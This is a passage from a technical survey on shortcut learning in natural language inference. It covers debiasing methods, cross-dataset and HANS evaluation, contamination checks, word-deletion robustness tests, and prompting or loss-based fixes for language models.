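Their hidden cue is simpler and cleaner than most cues in SNLI or MNLI, so the shift may differ in size on those datasets. But NLI models do have other cues they can use, and a HANS score wouldn't show whether a model had switched from relying on word overlap to relying on words in the hypothesis. The debiased models in UNMASK still scored below chance on ANLI, which is consistent with such a switch but has other possible explanations.

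### Testing on other datasets

Another approach is to train on one NLI dataset and test on others, assuming they don't share its cues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) checked this assumption with hypothesis-only classifiers. It reports AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A classifier trained on SNLI scored 0.62 on SICK, whose hypotheses weren't written to fit a label, and 0.51 on JOCI. One trained on MNLI scored 0.61 on SICK but 0.46 on JOCI, where the cues it learned were slightly misleading.

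On JOCI, debiasing could improve a model trained on MNLI just by making it ignore misleading cues. DIIN's accuracy there rose from 41.2% to between 45.7% and 48.8%, depending on the strength of debiasing. On SICK the cues help, so a gain is better evidence that the model learned something else. The best settings gained 1.4 points on SICK after training on SNLI and 1.6 after training on MNLI, while other settings lost accuracy. These gains are small and were chosen from several settings, so they are weak evidence of better inference.

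Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, extended the comparison to 14 test sets. They trained a simple BiLSTM on SNLI with five debiasing methods:

| Training | SNLI | Average of 14 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 49.4% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial removal | 78.4% | 50.5% |
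| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| DRiFt | 71.3% | 52.7% |

Every method improved the average, which Zhang and colleagues see as evidence of better generalisation. But the gains were at most 3.3 points, even though they tuned each method on held-out parts of the same 14 datasets. Always choosing each dataset's most common label gives 47.1%. A random forest using 19 hand-made features, such as measures of word similarity, reaches 53.2%, more than any of the debiased models. BERT with ordinary training averages 62.2%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found smaller gains on ten other datasets. Debiasing seems to help a little on other datasets, but much less than better pretraining does.

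### When another dataset misses the shortcut

An average over other datasets may also be a poor measure of shortcut reliance. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this for question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked ten models trained on the dataset SQuAD by accuracy on SQuAD and on five other datasets, and by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation items by whether each shortcut works and calculated how much accuracy drops when it doesn't.

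The agreement between two rankings is given as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Ranking by accuracy on | Agreement with ranking by shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Accuracy on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions was a worse guide to shortcut reliance than ordinary accuracy on SQuAD. With ten models, the standard error of τ for unrelated rankings is about 0.25, so the differences among the top four datasets mean little. The gap between those four and the bottom two is large, and Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual format of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions partly explains it. Some of the datasets also share SQuAD's shortcuts. A RoBERTa trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA relied on them about five times as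 much as one trained on SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA gave the best ranking, so a dataset can help detect a shortcut even if models trained on it learn that shortcut.

Štefánik and colleagues left NLI out of the study because they could find only three documented shortcuts for it, too few for this kind of ranking. Their results are still a reason to distrust averages across NLI datasets unless someone has checked how the cue relates to the label in each test set. SNLI's hypothesis cues, for example, still help on SICK. The results are much less relevant to HANS, because its makers chose items on which overlap doesn't predict the label, whereas the study's question-answering datasets were mostly built for other purposes. None of the ten models is described as debiased, so the study also doesn't show whether a gain from debiasing would follow the same pattern.

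## Testing language models whose training data are unknown

HANS is out-of-distribution for a BERT model trained on MNLI because word overlap between premise and hypothesis predicts entailment in MNLI but not in HANS. A large language model can judge NLI pairs from a prompt without fine-tuning, and its developers rarely publish its pretraining data, which may include MNLI, HANS and papers explaining how HANS works. It is therefore unclear what a test set would have to differ from to be out-of-distribution, and a good score could also come from memorized answers.

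### What "out-of-distribution" can still mean

The old sense of "out-of-distribution" still fits small models. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) uses a model with 0.8 billion parameters that scores at chance level before fine-tuning (34% on SNLI and 33% on ANLI), so everything it can do on the task comes from fine-tuning. After training on SNLI, with graphs of the sentences as input, it reached about 89% on SNLI but only 28.5% to 33.0% on ANLI's three rounds (September 2026). Further training on ANLI raised the scores on those rounds to 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9% but lowered the SNLI score by 11 points.

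For prompted models, *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) treats a test set as out-of-distribution if it differs in distribution from the demonstrations, the labelled examples in the prompt. HANS therefore counts as out-of-distribution when the demonstrations come from SNLI. But eight SNLI pairs are too few to teach a model that "nobody" goes with contradiction. A model that uses that cue probably learned it in pretraining, perhaps from SNLI itself. It is easier to determine whether a test set breaks the link between cue and label, because that depends on the test items and not on the model's training data.

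### Damaging the sentences

A model can get an item right by drawing the inference, by using a cue, or by having memorized the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish cue use from memorization in November 2026 by deleting words from items. If a model has memorized items, it should be more accurate on those items after deletion than on altered items it has not seen. A model that uses hypothesis cues should be more accurate on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and should lose this advantage when the deletion removes the cue words. The two explanations can overlap, since a model trained on MNLI's training pairs may have learned their cues without memorizing any test item.

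The evaluation covered eight language models. Four have open weights, and two of those, the OLMo 3 models, also have public pretraining data. The most common deletion removes every noun, so "The committee did not approve the budget" becomes "The did not approve the". The remaining text entails almost nothing but still contains "not".

Because the models start from different scores, the researchers report the share of above-chance performance that survives:

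*R* = 100 × (*s*_damaged − *c*) / (*s*_intact − *c*),

where *s* is accuracy and *c* is chance. OLMo 3 32B falls from 90.8% to 73.3% on MNLI without nouns, so it keeps (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3), or 70%. On ANLI's first round it falls from 74.0% to 42.5% and keeps 23%.

Damaged input also pushes many models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer on 87% of MNLI items with the nouns removed, compared with 52% of intact items. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each answer's average score over all items from its score on the current item, then pick the answer with the highest result. Suppose the log-probabilities of "neutral", "entailment" and "contradiction" average −0.2, −3.0 and −2.5, and one item has −0.3, −1.6 and −2.8. The raw answer is "neutral". After subtraction the scores are −0.1, +1.4 and −0.3, so the corrected answer is "entailment",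 whose log-probability on this item is well above its average.

DeepSeek keeps 22% of its MNLI performance by raw accuracy and 49% after the correction. The correction can be applied without knowing the correct labels, but it suits only test sets whose labels are about equally common. It would create errors on Naik's antonym pairs, which are all contradictions.

The table gives raw accuracy on intact items and the share kept without nouns. ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

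| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, kept | ANLI, intact | ANLI, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
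| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly all keep 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral's MNLI figure, the lowest, is probably too low because its provider returns no answer scores, which makes the correction impossible. Model size makes little difference on MNLI, as the two OLMo models show.

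Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast to the datasets, since MNLI has more cues that survive the deletion than ANLI does. Part of the contrast may also arise because ANLI's long premises are full of facts about people, places and dates, so its inferences may need the deleted words more. When numbers are deleted, the four open models keep 96% to 98% on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. These results also suggest that ANLI's inferences depend more on the deleted words, since numbers are not a well-known cue in MNLI.

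Grok 4.7, whose reasoning can't be turned off, is the exception. It does better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI, and it keeps about as much accuracy on one as on the other when the items are altered. This is weak evidence that reasoning models in general don't follow the pattern, because it comes from one model, scored by raw accuracy on the first 400 items of each task.

### Had the models seen the items?

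None of the contamination checks linked exposure to robustness. In one check, the researchers hid a word and had Qwen3.8 guess it. In the sentence-pair tasks, it guessed 43% to 70% of the words exactly, but it could copy most of them from the other sentence, so this rate doesn't show that it had memorized the items. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, it guessed 23% to 35% exactly, and the rate was about as high on ANLI as on MNLI.

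They also searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo 3 models, for 13-word sequences from the premises, and found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia, and 21% of MNLI's. If exposure to the text in pretraining made models robust, they would be more robust on ANLI than on MNLI. They then compared items whose premises they had found with the rest, for four models, four datasets and five kinds of damage. In seven of the 80 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and these differences went in both directions. Chance would produce about four such intervals. The average difference was −0.8 points.

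A premise copied from Wikipedia appears there without a hypothesis or label, so these comparisons test a model's familiarity with the text more than its memory of the test item. Items whose hypotheses were also found would allow a better comparison, but the search found only 10 to 18 of them per task. It would also miss paraphrased or reformatted copies.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a similar result with a different method in *Lost in Inference*. They pretrained two Llama-style models themselves, so they knew the training data. They marked test items that share eight-token sequences with that data, and compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the unmarked items. The overlap barely raised scores on SNLI, MNLI and HANS. On ANLI the measured effect jumped at the strictest threshold, which they attribute to the tiny number of unmarked items left. They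 found almost no overlap for HANS, but the check is weak there because many HANS sentences have fewer than eight words. It might miss the overlap even if the training data contained the whole set.

The evidence for cues on MNLI itself is mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 54.3%, and split the items into those it got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones, OLMo 3 7B's fell 4.0 less and Qwen3.8's fell 2.0 less. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the same three models' scores fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. We would expect both results if the models relied on cues. But the other five models didn't show both, and GPT-4o's score fell 9.2 points more on the easy items without nouns.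 The classifier uses only one or two words at a time, so the hard items may well contain cues too.

### Items that no model could have seen

The stronger test uses 368 new items. Their premises come from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and two language models outside the study wrote the hypotheses. For some items, the models were given MNLI's instructions, with MNLI pairs as examples. For others, the instructions ruled out the best-known hypothesis cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the results, and the researchers kept an item only if everyone who labelled it agreed with the intended label and nobody flagged a problem. This left 168 items of the first kind and 148 of the second, plus 52 pairs from revisions of the same article.

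| | MNLI style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Language models, intact items | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Share kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Share kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models retain more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other items when the nouns are removed. This order reverses in all seven models tested with the function words removed. Memorization of the items can't explain either result.

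The difference can be small for a single model. DeepSeek keeps 53% on one style and 49% on the other, and with so few items the standard error of that difference is about eight points. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same items. The reversal is larger, at 12 to 26 points, but cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so they may keep more of their content when reduced to nouns and verbs. Most items had a single annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

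These models score 93% to 98% on intact cue-free items. A model that depended on hypothesis cues would do badly there, so they can evidently judge such pairs without cues. But the same models get more right on MNLI-style items once the nouns are removed, which means they can also use cues. A high score on MNLI therefore doesn't show whether a model reached its answers by inference or by using cues.

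The items are easy, partly because the researchers discarded those that people disagreed about, and the instructions didn't rule out word overlap as a cue. The deletions show just how a model handles broken sentences. It might rely on "not" only when little else is left. Testing whether cues also sway it on intact pairs would require new items in which the cues don't predict the label.

World knowledge can also keep scores high. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the same kind of test on biomedical yes/no questions, each paired with a passage of evidence. Without the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. On the recent test sets, a classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the models probably answered from biomedical knowledge.

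### Scores on HANS and ANLI, with dates

Published scores for prompted models depend heavily on the prompt. Min, Yang and Wein gave GPT-4o no examples, while Honda and Oka gave it eight:

| Model | Study | Examples in prompt | HANS | ANLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Min, Yang and Wein, June 2025 | 0 | 82% | – |
| GPT-4o | Honda and Oka, June 2025 | 8 | 88.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Honda and Oka, June 2025 | 8 | 86.9% | 67.5% |
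| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Honda and Oka, June 2025 | 8 | 73.1% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026 | 0 | – | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026 | 0 | – | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026 | 0 | – | 77.9% |

Two of the studies report ANLI averages for GPT-4o that differ by seven points. On MNLI, Min, Yang and Wein report 91% accuracy for the model, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who used one prompt template throughout, report 81.5%. A gap of that size between two models tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The HANS scores are also from models several generations old.

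ANLI has become easier over time, but in November 2024 no base model that Madaan and colleagues tested, up to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, exceeded 70% on the third round. MNLI is less useful for comparing the strongest models. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest model's errors on MNLI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, so a gain of a few points may only mean closer agreement with particular annotators.

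Small prompted models still score well below fine-tuned encoders. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports 80.9% on MNLI for prompted Gemma 2 9B and 91.1% for a fine-tuned DeBERTa (November 2026). Anyone who needs a small, cheap NLI model therefore still has a reason to fine-tune one, and to worry about the biases it may learn.

### Explanations in the prompt

A prompted model has no training loss to reweight, so researchers change the prompt instead. Honda and Oka start from an existing method in which each demonstration includes an explanation of its correct label. Their own version, X²-ICL, adds an explanation for every label, including the wrong ones. GPT-4o writes these from one hand-made example per label. The model under test then writes a case for entailment, one for neutral and one for contradiction, and picks the label with the most valid reasoning. The results are averages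 over four draws of demonstrations and test items, with up to 500 items from each test set:

| Model | Prompt | SNLI | HANS | Stress tests | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | labels only | 91.0% | 88.1% | 78.3% | 70.7% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | X²-ICL | 90.3% | 88.9% | 82.4% | 77.4% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | labels only | 89.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% | 74.0% | 64.5% | 64.1% |
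| Gemini 1.5 Pro | X²-ICL | 82.7% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 75.5% | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | labels only | 87.2% | 73.1% | 80.5% | 69.2% | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | X²-ICL | 84.0% | 85.4% | 82.5% | 74.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain of 12 points on HANS is much larger than the variation between draws, which could easily account for GPT-4o's gain of 0.8 points. Honda and Oka don't report HANS results separately for each label, so part of Gemini's gain could come from answering "entailment" less often.

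The familiar trade-off also appears here, with Gemini 1.5 Pro losing seven points on SNLI. Honda and Oka suggest that a model does well on SNLI by following patterns in the demonstrations, and that generated explanations lead it away from those patterns. They also mention SNLI's ambiguous labels as a possible reason. A model that argues for all three labels may find a defensible case for one the annotators didn't choose.

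Prompting GPT-4o to think step by step, with no explanations in the demonstrations, gives about two thirds of X²-ICL's improvement on ANLI. The model's average over the three rounds is 64.4% with labels only, 68.8% with step-by-step prompting, and 70.9% with X²-ICL. The remaining two points seem to come from considering each label in turn, which GPT-4o rarely did when the prompt asked for it without giving examples.

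The errors are also of a different kind. In one, GPT-4o reasoned that a film was not in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film, which contradicted the official label. In another, it used outside knowledge about a film director, and in a third, it drew a wrong conclusion about a driver's past races from the driver's current career. These mistakes do not resemble reliance on overlap, and they would lower its score on any test that requires judgements from the premise alone.

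### Writing the rule into the training loss

When someone does fine-tune a language model, they can describe the shortcut in words instead of building a bias model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, write two instructions, which they call priors. The positive one tells the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to answer "entailment" merely because the words overlap. The negative one recommends the overlap heuristic. The loss is

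L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋).

All three terms measure the loss on the correct label. L₀ uses the plain prompt, L₊ adds the positive prior and L₋ adds the negative one. Because of the minus sign, training makes the correct label less likely when the prompt recommends the heuristic. Gao and colleagues set γ to 0.1 to keep this term small, and they test the model without either prior.

The first test of the method used arithmetic examples that fit two rules equally well, "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's answers matched the first rule on 65% of test items and the second on 35%. With priors that specified which number to use, the model followed the intended rule on 96% to 100% of items.

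For NLI, they fine-tuned two models on 1,000 MNLI pairs and tested them on all of HANS (September 2026):

| Model | Training | HANS | Entailed | Non-entailed | MNLI matched (two labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary | 69.6% | 99.9% | 39.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | positive prior in the prompt | 70.6% | 98.9% | 42.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | both priors in the loss | 73.1% | 98.7% | 47.5% | 91.5% |
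| Qwen 2.5 7B | ordinary | 72.2% | 99.2% | 45.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | positive prior in the prompt | 71.5% | 99.5% | 43.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | both priors in the loss | 74.7% | 99.0% | 50.3% | 92.9% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, both models show a gap between the labels, as BERT does, but a smaller one. They were pretrained on far more text than BERT, yet they evidently still rely on overlap.

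The priors narrow the gap without pushing the models towards "non-entailment". The share of items that a model can work out without guessing, estimated from the two label scores, rises from 39% to 46% for Llama and from 44% to 49% for Qwen. This improvement must come mainly from the wording of the priors, since the training pairs can't have contributed much. If the 1,000 pairs are typical of MNLI, about six have complete overlap, and probably at most one or two of those break the heuristic.

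That wording draws heavily on HANS. The positive prior includes a warning against hypotheses that are "a subsequence or constituent of the premise", which covers two of the three heuristics that HANS targets. Gao and colleagues didn't use HANS to choose settings, but they wrote the priors knowing what it measures. They also give no standard deviations for HANS, and with only a few seeds, gains of 2.5 and 3.5 points could be due to chance.
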